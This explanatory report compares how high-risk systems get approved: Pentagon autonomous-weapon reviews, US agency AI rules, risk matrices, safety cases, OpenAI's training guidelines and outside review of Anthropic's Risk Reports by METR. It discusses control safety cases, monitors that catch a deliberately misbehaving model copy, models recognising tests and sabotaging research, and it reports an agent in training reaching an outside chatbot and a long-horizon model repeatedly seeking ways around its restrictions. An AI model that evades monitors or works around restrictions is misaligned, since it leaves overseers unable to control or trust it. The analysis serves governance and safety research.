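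In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls this a significant loophole. But the deputy secretary outranks the under secretaries who would have held the review, so a waiver moves the decision up the hierarchy. The U.S. Congress' *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, now requires the secretary of defense to report each waiver to the defence committees within 30 days, with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. The requirement also applies to any directive that replaces 3000.09.

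Outsiders have very little evidence on whether the review works. In 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had needed the review. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions or any that did may have received a waiver. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials later repeatedly declined to tell a reporter whether the Pentagon had approved any systems under the 2023 version. A count of zero could mean that the rule steered engineers towards safer designs or that everyone found a way round it.

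Congress should now know more than the public does about the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The secretary must report on both to the defence committees every year until the end of 2029, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, to review it every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, so some details of the 2023 procedure may no longer apply. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a rapid rewrite and asked how the department would reduce them if it shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment.

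A Senate committee moved in the other direction. Its draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027, finished on 10 June, would write the existing review into law, so the Pentagon could no longer drop it by editing its own directive, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also have the department's operational test office check that the weapons work in realistic conditions. The three senior officials who conduct the review can't verify much without such tests, yet the Pentagon proposed cutting the test office's budget by two-thirds that year.

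Defenders also argue that a fixed procedure can help a weapon get approved. One supporter of the 2023 revision told Breaking Defense that the earlier version was more ambiguous and the new one "makes it easier". A programme manager who knows what three officials will ask for can start collecting it years ahead.

### One category for American civilian agencies

US civilian agencies follow a simpler rule, the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21. It replaced the previous administration's several risk tiers with a single "high-impact" category, according to ML Strategies (2025), a consulting firm. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect people, for example their civil rights, housing, jobs or safety.

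For those uses, agencies must follow minimum practices, including testing the system before deployment and assessing its impact. If a use doesn't comply, the agency must safely stop it. Approval stays inside the agency, and the rule doesn't require a more senior person to approve the most dangerous uses. Because all these uses fall into one category, an AI system that helps decide housing applications faces the same minimum requirements as one that helps decide whom to arrest.

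Each agency's Chief AI Officer can waive one or more of the practices, but must first find in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must publish its waivers, track them centrally and report them to the Office of Management and Budget, according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, a note from the law firm Wiley.

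Publication is a check that the Pentagon's waivers lack, but the Chief AI Officers who hold the waiver power are also expected to promote AI. A White House fact sheet recast them as "change agents and AI advocates", MeriTalk reported. An officer whose success depends on how widely the agency adopts AI has a reason to see a testing requirement as an obstacle to critical operations.

### How a team can score itself low

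Fixing the approver's rank does little good if the team that wants approval also chooses the risk level. In Canada, the department building a system fills in the questionnaire. Suppose its answers about a benefits system give a raw risk score of 55%. That is level 3, which starts just above 50%, so the deputy head would have to approve the system. Under the scoring rules of recent years, a department that earned at least 80% of the points for mitigation got 15% off its raw score. The benefits system would then score about 47%, which is level 2, and would need no special approval. The department would therefore have a strong reason to answer the mitigation questions generously, even without lying.

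Definitions also leave room for interpretation. An American agency could argue that an AI's output isn't a "principal basis" for its decisions because its staff also consider several other things. Whether that is true depends on how often the staff overrule the AI, which the agency may never have measured.

Because a military team rates each hazard separately, it can arrive at a low risk level even if it judges every hazard correctly. A vehicle might have 20 independent critical hazards, each with a 1 in 1,100 chance of occurring over the vehicle's life. Under the standard's suggested figures, each hazard counts as remote, so its risk level is Medium and the programme manager can accept all 20. But the chance that at least one occurs is about 1.8%. A single critical hazard with that probability would count as probable, and its risk level would be High.

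Defenders can point to several protections. A military team needs formal approval to change any of the matrix's definitions. The Air Force lets programme offices add numbers to the probability levels but nothing else, according to NDIA (2014). The users' representative takes part throughout a system's life, but their formal agreement is required only for serious and high risks, so a hazard that the team wrongly scores as medium doesn't need it. Canada publishes its assessments, so a journalist or a benefits lawyer can compare the answers with how the system treats people.

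The Pentagon's method of sorting by type is harder to manipulate, because whether a weapon selects its own targets depends on its design, which another engineer can check much more easily than a probability. However, the types go out of date. CSIS argues that the software linking the steps of an attack should be treated as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition of an autonomous weapon.

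The defenders' best reply is probably that having no rule about rank would be worse. Teams would still write the reports executives rely on, and they could decide for themselves whether to send one. Under the rule, a low score at least leaves a signed document that someone can challenge later.

### Risks without a track record

The matrix works best for hazards with a history of incidents. Frontier AI mostly lacks that history, so the team would have to guess the probability of harm, and that guess would determine who signs off.

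Testing can't easily fill the gap. The military standard's suggested definition of "remote" is a chance between one in 1,000 and one in a million over an item's life. To show with 95% confidence that the chance is below one in 1,000, engineers would need about 3,000 trials without an accident, each equivalent to a lifetime of use. Even then, the result would hold only if future use resembled the trials, and for AI systems it often won't, because attackers look for inputs that the testers missed.

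The 2012 standard addresses part of this problem. Because engineers can rarely estimate how likely a piece of software is to fail, it uses a different method for software. The team first assesses how much control the software has and how bad the worst accident could be, which determines how thoroughly they must analyse and test it. If the software has full control over something that could cause a critical or catastrophic accident, and the team hasn't finished the required work, they must record the software's contribution to the risk as High. The programme must then either do the work or ask the most senior official to accept the risk without it.

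This answers the objection well, because a team that doesn't know the risk has to send the decision to someone more senior, whereas a team that had to guess a probability would be tempted to guess low. OpenAI did something similar when it tightened security for Astra before it knew whether the model had reached the Critical level. The method only partly carries over to AI. Much of the required work is examining a program's design and code, but engineers can't read the billions of learned numbers behind a neural network's behaviour the way they read code, so a team could finish every task on the list and still not know what its model would do.

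The matrix can also work with rough estimates of probability. For a catastrophic accident, the risk level is Serious or High unless the team claims that the accident is improbable, which means a chance below one in a million. A team without good data can't honestly claim that, so the decision goes to someone above the programme manager.

That column covers any accident that causes at least one death, so an accident that kills one soldier gets the same severity rating as one that kills 10,000 civilians. If each had a one in two million chance of happening, both would be rated Medium and the programme manager could accept either. An organisation that wanted to use the matrix for frontier AI would need at least one more column, with a higher-ranking approver for the risks in it.

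Senior officials may also hand the work to staff with less power. The Institute for Law & AI makes this point about the busy members of a new Pentagon committee on advanced AI. An official of the right rank would still sign the decision, but someone more junior might have made the judgment behind it.

Choosing the right rank also does not settle how strong the evidence has to be. Directive 3000.09 requires its three officials to verify that the design minimises failures, which it explains as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It gives no figure for an acceptable level, so two sets of officials could both follow the rule and reach opposite decisions from the same test results.

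## The case for requiring a written argument that the system is safe

Supporters of safety cases would require the developer to show that the evidence is strong enough to go ahead. The developer's staff would write out the argument that the system is safe, and the approver would refuse if any part of it lacked evidence.

A report that lists test results leaves more of the reasoning to the reader. Suppose staff report that Heron, the invented coding model, did nothing harmful in 2,000 test sessions. The executive still has to judge whether this shows that Heron will do nothing seriously harmful when the company's engineers use it. It may not, for many reasons. For example, the tests may have been too short, or Heron may have recognised them as tests. In a safety case, staff have to write down how they get from the results to the conclusion, so a reader can challenge their reasoning.

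A safety case also makes gaps in the evidence easier to see. If nobody has tested Heron on week-long tasks, a test report will have nothing about them, and a busy reader may not notice. In a safety case, the claim that Heron is safe on long tasks would appear with no evidence beneath it.

OpenAI applied this burden of proof in August 2026, when it kept its largest planned training run on hold without anyone having to show that the run would be dangerous. The company wanted to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI has since built a similar default into the central control that can halt its research models. If the control fails, the models' output stops too, 日本時事新聞 reports.

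Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988, and armed forces use them too. *Safety Cases* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that safety cases can also help show decision-makers that frontier AI is safe. For some models, Anthropic's 2025 policy, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025), similarly required staff to develop an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels.

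### How a safety case is built

A safety case begins with a top claim, which should cover one version of a system and specify who will use it, for what purposes and over what period. "Heron is safe" is useless as a top claim because no finite amount of testing could support it. Scope is hard to define for general-purpose models. Ziosi and colleagues note that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature, particularly because a frontier model's capabilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools and systems they connect to it.

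The authors then divide the top claim into sub-claims that together would make it true, and keep dividing until they can support each one directly with evidence, such as a test result or an inspection. They also have to explain why the sub-claims are enough, because a case can have excellent evidence for every sub-claim it lists and still fail because it omits one.

Assumptions are things the authors rely on without proving them, for example that engineers will not switch off the monitoring. Defeaters are findings that would undermine a claim, either by showing that it is false or by showing only that the evidence for it is worthless. For example, if testers learned that the test questions were in Heron's training data, they would lose their reason to think it safe without gaining a new reason to think it dangerous.

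Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, with the top claim at the root and the evidence at the tips. The drawing helps reviewers find claims with nothing beneath them, but it doesn't show whether the evidence is good.

### A small case for Heron

Suppose Heron's developer wants its own engineers to use the model well before any release. The executives have decided to tolerate at most a 10% chance that Heron puts even one harmful change into the company's code unnoticed. The written argument's top claim is that 300 engineers can use the current version of Heron for 60 working days within that limit. Heron will have no access to the internet or to the systems that train other models.

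| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron rarely tries to do harm | No harmful act in 2,000 replays of real coding sessions | The replays resemble future work | Signs that Heron knew it was in a test |
| A monitor stops most attempts | It caught 190 of 200 attempts by a copy of Heron that testers had told to misbehave | Heron would hide its actions no better than the copy did | A method of hiding that the testers never tried |
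| Engineers catch most of what remains | They found 12 of 20 harmful changes that testers had planted | They will review as carefully in daily work | Reviews get shorter as Heron writes more code |

The chief executive should start with the arithmetic. If each engineer runs ten sessions a day, Heron will run 180,000 sessions. By a common statistical rule, when something has not happened in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Heron's 2,000 replays showed no harm, so its true rate of harm could still be as high as 0.15%. At that rate, 270 sessions would be harmful. The monitor would miss 5% of them, or about 14, and the engineers would miss 40% of those, leaving around five harmful changes in the company's code, far above the limit.

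None of the three results looks alarming in a list. The problem becomes clear only when someone considers them alongside how much use the company plans for.

The authors could run many more tests, improve the monitor or narrow the top claim. Suppose they limit the claim to a pilot with 30 engineers for ten working days, which is 3,000 sessions. The same calculation then gives an expected 0.09 harmful changes, or about a 9% chance of at least one, which is just within the limit.

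That margin should worry the chief executive, who can ask what happens if the real Heron hides its actions better than the testers' copy did. If the monitor caught 80% of attempts instead of 95%, the chance would rise to about 30%. The calculation also treats the monitor and the engineers as independent, but a change subtle enough to get past one may well get past the other. The test used only 20 planted changes, which is very few, and a reader should ask who designed them and whether the engineers knew they were being tested.

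The next question concerns the first defeater. If the testers saw signs in a tenth of the replays that Heron had recognised it was being tested, the authors need to explain why the other nine-tenths are still good evidence. It would be reasonable to refuse even the pilot until they can.

If the pilot goes ahead and reviewers find nothing harmful, the company will have 5,000 clean sessions instead of 2,000. The upper limit on the rate of harm then falls to 0.06%, provided the reviewers would have noticed any harm. The authors can use this to argue for a larger group. If the company updates Heron in the meantime, they have to show that the old evidence still applies to the new version.

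The case defends one plan, and whether the executives also need to see the alternatives is a separate question.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after an agent in training reached an outside chatbot. During the pause, on 28 September, it published guidelines for safety cases that cover the training of frontier models.

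OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. It now wants documentation before a training run continues, and it hopes this documentation will eventually meet the standard of a safety case.

The technical part covers three kinds of safeguard, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻:

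- Alignment training, which includes checking the training data and tasks for flaws that would reward a model for cheating, and tracking whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test.
- Containment, which means securing both the isolated environment where the model works and the infrastructure beneath it. Testers keep looking for weaknesses, and the company keeps tamper-proof records of what its agents did.
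- Monitoring that catches known kinds of misbehaviour reliably. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert by a deadline, the affected training run pauses automatically.

After the training team finishes its safety case, another staff member looks for flaws in the argument, independently assesses the risk and writes a dissent report. The training team must respond to the report. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the training run.

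This is a large change from version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework*, under which leadership could decide without waiting for its advisers. A head of safety with a veto can block a run without having to persuade anyone. All the named reviewers still work for the company, though, and the research leader among them may badly want the run to go ahead.

The guidelines also hold the leaders of a training run accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). That gives them a reason to take the work seriously, but it could also give them a reason to want a case that reads well. It therefore matters a lot whether the company rewards a leader who reports that the case has failed.

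Internal overseers such as the board's Safety and Security Committee can read the safety case, and auditors get enough access to check it. A plan must be ready for pausing every affected run at once if someone finds a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw. This is perhaps the most useful provision because it links the safety case to the decision to pause, and a team that has listed its assumptions knows which discoveries should stop the training.

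The last part deals with investigations after a model has seriously misbehaved. Researchers should run experiments to find out what in training caused the behaviour, and staff can ask for the raw records. 凤凰网 adds that the company should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models. Otherwise its faults could spread to models whose own safety cases never mention it. OpenAI would tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish the findings when the investigation ends.

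OpenAI was already implementing these recommendations in September and expected to keep changing them. By November, it also required safety reviews between the stages of a model's lifecycle, though it sets these rules itself and can change them.

### Templates and trials

Researchers have published several templates for arguing that a frontier AI system is safe, most of them sketches about hypothetical systems. They differ mainly in the reason for considering a model safe.

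The simplest argument that a system is safe is that the model isn't capable of the harm. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), several of them from the AI Security Institute, worked this out for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They start from the ways an attacker could use a model, choose test tasks that stand in for each one, and argue that a model that fails the tasks could not help much with the real attacks. The weak point is that testers who don't get the best out of a model will underestimate it.

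Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) applied similar reasoning to real models in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They ran 16 tests of whether models could evade oversight and understand their own circumstances well enough to scheme against their developers. No model they tested showed a worrying level of either ability. But an argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability holds only until a more capable model arrives. OpenAI has classified Astra as Critical, so it can no longer argue that its best model lacks dangerous cyber capability.

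A developer whose model is capable of harm can argue instead that its controls would prevent harm even if the model tried to cause it. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) outlines such an argument for an agent inside an AI company that might leak sensitive data. One team sets up the controls, and another builds a version of the model that tries to beat them in a realistic test environment. The developer must then show that the attacking team drew out the model's full ability to beat the controls, that the controls work at least as well in real use as in the test, and that it extrapolated cautiously from the test to real use. Heron's second sub-claim is a small version of this argument, with the same weak points.

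To assess the risk of people misusing an AI model, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring how much effort it takes to get past its safeguards. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, they used a mathematical model to estimate from this measurement how many attackers would give up and how much harm the rest could do. A refusal rate alone, like the one OpenAI reported for Astra, does not provide these estimates. The figures for attackers' behaviour still come largely from expert judgment.

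The most ambitious argument is that the model won't try to do harm. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) examined this argument in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, using the example of an AI system that does research and might sabotage its employer's work. Its developers would train it through debate, in which AI systems point out flaws in each other's answers. The case depends on four claims: the system has become good at debating, good debaters are mostly honest, the system will stay honest in use, and the setting can tolerate some errors. The paper's main result is a list of research problems to solve before the argument would be convincing.

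Anthropic came closer to a working case in 2025 with a pilot report in which it argued that the risk of sabotage by its deployed models was very low but not completely negligible. METR, an outside reviewer, agreed with the conclusion but disagreed with parts of the reasoning. The exercise showed that a company can write such an argument about a real model and that outsiders can find detailed faults in it, but it couldn't show that the conclusion was right.

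Some of the evidence these arguments need is getting weaker. Controls often depend on monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in autumn 2026, warn in their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. One of them had co-led the company's safety cases programme. Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as expecting the main methods of checking alignment to degrade further and models to become more aware of being tested. If they are right, a developer could test its next model more thoroughly than its last and still have a weaker case that it is safe.

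### Risks that nobody listed

A safety case covers only the dangers its writers thought of. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that when staff began using a model that could work alone for very long periods, it misbehaved in ways that none of the company's tests before deployment had captured. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. Some of its individual steps looked acceptable, but nobody would have approved the whole sequence. A safety case based on the earlier tests could have been careful and complete by its writers' standards and still have missed this behavior.

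Defenders reply that developers should limit the first use of a system and treat its safety case as unfinished. OpenAI was able to pause use of its model because it had limited access and was monitoring it. It then turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that examines the whole task and can interrupt it. When the company replayed situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

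The replays tested failures that OpenAI already knew about, so they are weak evidence about unexpected ones. The pause better supports the defenders' reply, because it worked even though no one had predicted the failure.

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes a systematic way to make such updates. The developer would link claims to measurements from the running system, and a measurement outside its expected range would prompt a review of the claims that depend on it. For Heron, a fall in the time engineers spend reviewing code could cause the third sub-claim to be re-examined before anything went wrong.

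Updating the safety case helps only if the company can survive and reverse the first failure. The company can undo a bad change to Heron's code, but it can't undo an attack on a power grid or the publication of a model's weights. For decisions like those, the case has to be good enough on the first day, even though that is when its writers know least.

### The Nimrod and the paper exercise

People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She thought engineers would find more problems if they tried to show how a system could be unsafe. The risk of this bias is greater when the people writing the safety argument have colleagues waiting to launch the system.

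The worst known example is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, in September 2006. It caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, investigated for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

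Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for some 30 years, so preparing the safety argument became a matter of filling in forms. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% or so unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer. The Ministry of Defence's team failed to manage the work properly. QinetiQ, an outside company that was supposed to provide independent advice, endorsed the work without checking it adequately.

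An AI company could make the same mistake. If its last five models caused no serious harm, the staff writing the safety case for the sixth may feel they already know it is safe. They would have less reason for confidence than the Nimrod's engineers, since each model can do things its predecessors could not.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases. He concluded that a competent one would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident. He recommended calling them "risk cases", to discourage people from starting with the conclusion, and making them short, easy to understand and produced by people who know the aircraft. On this view, the Nimrod accident is evidence only against bad safety cases. It is also evidence that a large organisation can produce a bad safety case, have outsiders review it and still not notice that it is bad.

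OpenAI's dissent report answers Leveson directly by making it someone's job to find flaws. It will work only if that person can write a harsh report without suffering for it. Korbak and colleagues believe that the way OpenAI handled their dismissals has made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. They deny exceeding their job mandates in their dealings with outside experts. Whatever the truth about the dismissals, a dissenter who fears losing their job is likely to report less serious flaws.

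Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on shared norms for attacking the kinds of safety case they each make, and on common limits on development, based partly on how well a model predicts text. A shared standard would make it harder for each company to choose a lenient critic. Davidmanheim points out that the measurements would need care. Anthropic's models divide words into more pieces than OpenAI's do, so a simple comparison of prediction scores per piece would make Anthropic's models look more advanced than they are.

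### How sure the authors are

A safety argument's top claim is usually written as a true-or-false statement, although its writers can rarely be certain of it. Defenders of safety arguments therefore want the writers to state their confidence. An executive who reads "we are about 80% confident that the monitor would catch a serious attempt" can ask what accounts for the other 20%.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to put numbers on confidence in a safety case about cyber misuse. They found this hard, but the attempt improved the argument. They also suggested ways to decide which defeaters to investigate first and to explain confidence to executives. The numbers may therefore be most useful while the case is still being written, when its writers can use a low number to decide where to do more work.

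Confidence in a case also falls quickly as the number of claims it depends on grows. If a case needs five independent sub-claims and its authors are 90% sure of each, they should be only about 59% sure of all five. A reader who sees five strong-looking sections could easily think the whole case is 90% certain.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as "nascent" and want to rethink the foundations of these cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* recommends that companies share what they learn from writing and reviewing safety cases, and that governments consider using them to check compliance with future rules. A government that used them this way now would be relying on a method whose users still disagree about what a good safety case looks like.

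## The case for giving approval or review to people outside management

The people who write, criticise and approve a safety case usually all work for the company that wants to use the model, and many of them own shares in it. Supporters of outside review argue that even honest people who gain from a release will tend to find thin evidence good enough, and that colleagues with the same interest will tend not to notice. They also argue that it is unfair for people outside the company to bear risks they had no part in accepting. For example, criminals could use Heron, the invented model that can find flaws in browsers, to rob a bank's customers.

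"Oversight" can mean any of three powers:

- The power to be informed: outsiders receive the evidence and the decision, and can ask questions.
- The power to comment publicly: outsiders can publish a disagreement for customers, investors and the company's own staff to read.
- The power to block: the company can't go ahead without the outsiders' consent, or must stop when they order it to.

Suppose outside reviewers conclude that Heron's filters are too weak. If they only have a right to be informed, the chief executive can release the model anyway. If they can publish, the chief executive can still release it, but has to defend the decision to people who have read the criticism. If they can block, the chief executive can't release Heron until the filters improve. Some bodies have one of these powers without the others. A board can usually block a release but rarely publishes its doubts, and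 an outside evaluator may be free to publish but have no power to block.

### Anthropic's board and trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, giving members with no financial stake in the company the power to choose a majority of the board over time. Replacing directors is slow and drastic, so the trust's influence over a particular model depends on narrower powers.

Most of the time, the trust and the board only have a right to be informed. Besides the approved Risk Reports, the trust gets regular briefings on training, tests and safeguards, and the board gets a quarterly update on suspected breaches of the policy.

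Anthropic gives people outside management the power to refuse approval only when a Risk Report relies heavily on marginal risk. A company that makes this argument is in effect admitting that the danger is high but claiming that rival developers would create most of it anyway. It could justify almost any release this way.

This gives the executives a lot of discretion, because they choose how to argue for a release. If they conclude that the absolute risk is low, they don't need anyone else's consent. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued in February 2026 that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research would be very low even if every developer had similar models and practices. METR agreed. Anthropic therefore didn't need to mention its rivals when arguing about that threat, and the board and the trust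 had no veto.

The timing weakens the veto further. A Risk Report covers models that are already public or in use inside the company, so a refusal would often come after release. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify what would then happen to the models.

According to Anthropic, the trust gained two more powers in April 2026. It can request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers the company selects. The approval requirement matters because a company choosing its own reviewers can pick lenient ones. The power to request a review only matters if the trust uses it. The trust had not done so when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the August 2026 report, and in *Anthropic Risk Report* he thought it should at least do so next time. The trust also gets about two pages for closing comments in Anthropic's annual public benefit report (Anthropic, 2026).

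### Owners, challengers and auditors

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) proposes that AI developers divide responsibility for risk as banks and listed companies have done for decades. Each serious risk would have a risk owner, a named senior manager responsible for it. A committee of senior managers would make go/no-go decisions under written rules. A chief risk officer, with a staff of specialists, would advise and challenge these managers, but would own no risks and make no risk decisions. Without such a person, the paper argues, deadlines and performance targets are likely to take priority over managing risk.

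By this standard, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has too many jobs, since the same person approves decisions and monitors whether the company follows its rules for making them. Someone who approved Heron in March is poorly placed to tell the board in June that the approval was a mistake.

Campos and colleagues give the next check to a board committee for audit or risk. Internal auditors would report to that committee and could investigate any process in the company. Outside auditors would supply technical knowledge that the internal auditors may lack. Auditors who can question any engineer are useful because managers at each level have a reason to pass on good news and hold back bad news.

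Auditors also need something definite to check. In the paper's invented example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, triggers a level of security meant to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year. An auditor can verify the score and inspect the security. It is much harder to verify that a model with that score and that security stays below the 1% limit, and Campos and colleagues concede that this is difficult with current methods.

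The proposal is based on practice in other industries, not on a trial at an AI company. Many banks had chief risk officers and risk committees before the 2008 financial crisis, so the structure alone guarantees little. But it does make it harder for one executive to write the rules, apply them and judge the result.

### When Anthropic must call in a reviewer

Anthropic describes outside review of its Risk Reports as an experiment, since no established organisations or procedures exist for it. Unless the trust asks for one, the company must complete a full review only when two conditions hold together:

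- The report covers a "highly capable" model. Anthropic must have concluded either that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress. The second test requires about twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, so that one year brings as much progress as two used to.
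- The company has "significantly redacted" the public version, so that an outside reader could not meaningfully judge whether its conclusions are right.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes "highly capable" as a very high bar. Whether that bar is met also depends on Anthropic's own conclusion. The redaction test is easier to trigger, because any one of the officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can declare that a report meets it. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that it would not count the acceleration threshold as crossed if AI tools were speeding up research enormously but other factors were slowing it down, so that overall progress stayed level.

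Once a review is due, the terms are fairly generous. The reviewer gets the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic may withhold only what it cannot legally share or must withhold to protect its legal rights. The company can divide the sections among several reviewers if at least one of them sees each section. It asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days.

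Reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound. They state which claims they dispute and what would reduce the risk. They also judge the redactions, including whether the hidden passages are relevant to any disagreement. This is useful because readers who can't see a passage can still learn whether an expert who has seen it thinks it matters.

A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individual reviewers can't have close personal relationships with its staff. A reviewer's income and reputation also shouldn't depend entirely on continued work for AI companies. The main weakness is again that the executives approve the report before the formal review begins, and the board and the trust may finish with it before the reviewer does. Anthropic hopes to have reviews completed before the board and the trust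 look at the report, but has not promised to.

### What METR disputed

Anthropic has brought in METR more often than this rule requires. In March 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the company's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, after reading an unredacted version. In May, it published a review of the section of the February Risk Report on whether the same model could automate research. The May review is the best public illustration of what an outside reviewer can add.

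Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe was very low. Its models had outgrown most of its automated tests, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to the tools around it, Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher. METR found several faults:

- The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have ticked the same box.
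- Five of the 16 at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with those five by direct message, but not with the colleagues whose answers were reassuring.
- The company then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.
- The survey's wording leaned towards the answer the company hoped for. One table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".
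- Anthropic had ruled out only full automation. If AI did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people chose the direction, research could still speed up enormously.

METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, and it expected the company to correct the miscount. It also agreed that the risk was very low. But METR (2026) said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, there were no credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research.

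This greatly strengthens the case for outside comment. Anthropic's experts had written the section and colleagues had reviewed it, but a small outside team still found that its main evidence could not support its conclusion. The review is less reassuring about the decision to release the model, because nobody could have had months of public use to look back on at that point.

METR then reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version and called their review relatively lightweight in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but asked for no redactions, and METR kept all its conclusions.

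The dispute over the other section was sharper. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

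A small difference in that estimate could affect whether Anthropic has to accept a review. In early November the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thought the company had already met it. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, without having seen the unredacted evidence. Anthropic had allowed METR to do a review anyway, but a less willing company could have used the 1.97 figure to refuse one.

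Alongside the review, METR published a broader study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment of evidence that, by METR's own account, often had several plausible interpretations. That is better than trusting Anthropic's judgment of itself, but readers still can't check the reasoning.

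### Evaluators inside the building

A reviewer who works from a finished report sees only what its authors chose to include. Embedded evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee, so they can observe a model's training, follow the decisions about it and question the staff. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six evaluators from METR started on these terms at Anthropic in October 2026 and that the company can't veto what they publish. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had kept a general right to veto METR's reviews.

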